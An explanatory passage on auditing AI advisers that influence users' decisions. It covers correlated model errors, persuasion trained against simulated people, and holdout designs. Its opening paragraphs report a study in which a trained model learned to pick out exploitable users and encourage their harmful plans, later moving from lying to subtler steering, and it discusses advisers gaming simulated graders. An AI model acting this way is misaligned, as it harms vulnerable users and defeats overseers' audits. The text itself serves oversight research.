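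In the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users had to respond this way for the model to learn to recognise them from context and encourage their harmful plans. It treated everyone else properly. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings, but in one, the trained model switched from outright lying to subtler steering. Public tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in the model's behaviour.

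Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to be exploitable and did not test real users, so we can't estimate from their results how many people an adviser could manipulate this way. The results suggest that an auditor should examine conversations with vulnerable users separately, because even if the adviser changed the decision of every user in a group making up 2% of the total, its average effect would rise by only two percentage points.

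### When one model family supplies both sides

A company might build its adviser and its simulated users from the same language model because it already has access to that model. Both would have learned from the same data and might rate the same arguments as convincing. The simulated Ruth could accept an argument that wouldn't persuade the real Ruth, or fail to notice that a sentence is misleading because the model simulating her would have written it too.

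Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed more often if they had the same architecture (by about 8 percentage points) or came from the same company (by about 7 points). More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models.

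Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others. A grader that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct, so graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. A simulated person could favour an adviser from its own model family for a similar reason, but none of these studies tested that, and choosing the wrong option on an exam question is quite different from being persuaded by an argument about bank data.

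Similarity in open-ended writing is harder to measure. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. The similarity between two models' answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that answers to the same request can score highly while expressing different ideas. They used 0.8 as their main threshold for sameness, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above it. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

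Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, so their figures can't show whether models resemble one another more than people do. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison and found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

An auditor can test for favouritism by pairing each adviser with simulated people from each model family. In this invented example, two advisers have equal effects on real users.

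| Effect in percentage points | Adviser from family A | Adviser from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated users from family A | 32 | 24 |
| Simulated users from family B | 24 | 32 |

With only one set of simulated users, the auditor would wrongly conclude that one adviser was more influential than the other. Averaging the two sets gives 28 points for each adviser, which removes the false difference between them. But both figures are still 8 points too high because the simulated users in both sets overreact to persuasion, and the auditor cannot detect this by comparing simulations.

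Adding more model families doesn't help much if they make similar errors. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each model's error and $c$ is the correlation between the errors of any two, averaging $m$ models gives an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

When Kim and colleagues had models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If simulated effects had the same correlation and a typical error of 10 points, averaging ten models would reduce the error only to 8.3 points, compared with 3.2 if the errors were independent. The true correlation may be lower than 0.65, because they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any mistake in that rating counts as an error for both.

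### The same simulation as a sales tool

A company that wants Ruth's agreement can use the audit's simulation of her to find the message most likely to win it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges this risk in the kind of model it recommends, because a model that knows a person's values and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its appeals to them. Over time, such a model might also shift the person's wishes to suit the company, and then appear to be serving those wishes.

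Researchers already train persuaders on simulated people. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes one such system and warns that simulated users can be biased and drift from their intended behaviour. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the training also used estimates of how persuaded the simulated person was after each turn. This worked better than rewarding only the final outcome, and the persuader remained effective with simulated people built on other models.

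That doesn't show these persuaders would work as well on real people. Moore and colleagues found that their advisers ranked differently depending on the simulator. They compare studying an unrealistic simulated person to reward hacking, in which a system scores high without achieving what its designers wanted.

Still, a simulation may be accurate enough for selling long before it is accurate enough for auditing. If it helps a company choose messages that raise agreement from 70% to 72% among a million users, the company gains 20,000 agreements without needing to know whose they are. The company can also test the messages on real users and keep the ones that work. An auditor who has to judge whether Ruth herself would have agreed without the adviser needs a much more accurate simulation.

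### Outside auditors and new holdouts

An outside auditor could reduce this risk by keeping the files and simulations away from the company and reporting totals rather than individual predictions. The auditor would also need to limit the number of reports. If the company can submit a hundred versions of the adviser and learn each one's score, it can use the audit to train the adviser without seeing a simulated user.

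Independence doesn't make the simulation more accurate, though, and an outside auditor may well use a model from the same family as the adviser's. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant it trains changes. They suggest retraining the simulator as training proceeds, accounting for its uncertainty, and starting simulated conversations from the beginnings of real ones. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users, so that an agent can't do well just by getting the simulator's approval.

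The final check still has to involve people. Zhou and colleagues call for human validation whenever developers use simulated users, and Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of model and grader against known correct answers. For an audit, the equivalent is a new randomised holdout for each version of the adviser.

A company that uses holdouts to choose between versions also needs a separate holdout to measure the effect of the version it picks. If it tests 20 versions that all have a true effect of 20 points, each with its own holdout of 400 people, the lowest estimate will be about 15 points by chance. Retesting that version on 400 new people would give an estimate of 20 on average, but repeating the test would not remove an error in the simulation.

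If the company retrains its adviser often, it could keep a small holdout running all the time. With 40,000 new users a month, it could show only the plain page to 1% of them, or 400 people. The company could then find out within about a month if the adviser's effect on simulated users had fallen from 17 points to 8 while its effect on real users stayed at 20.
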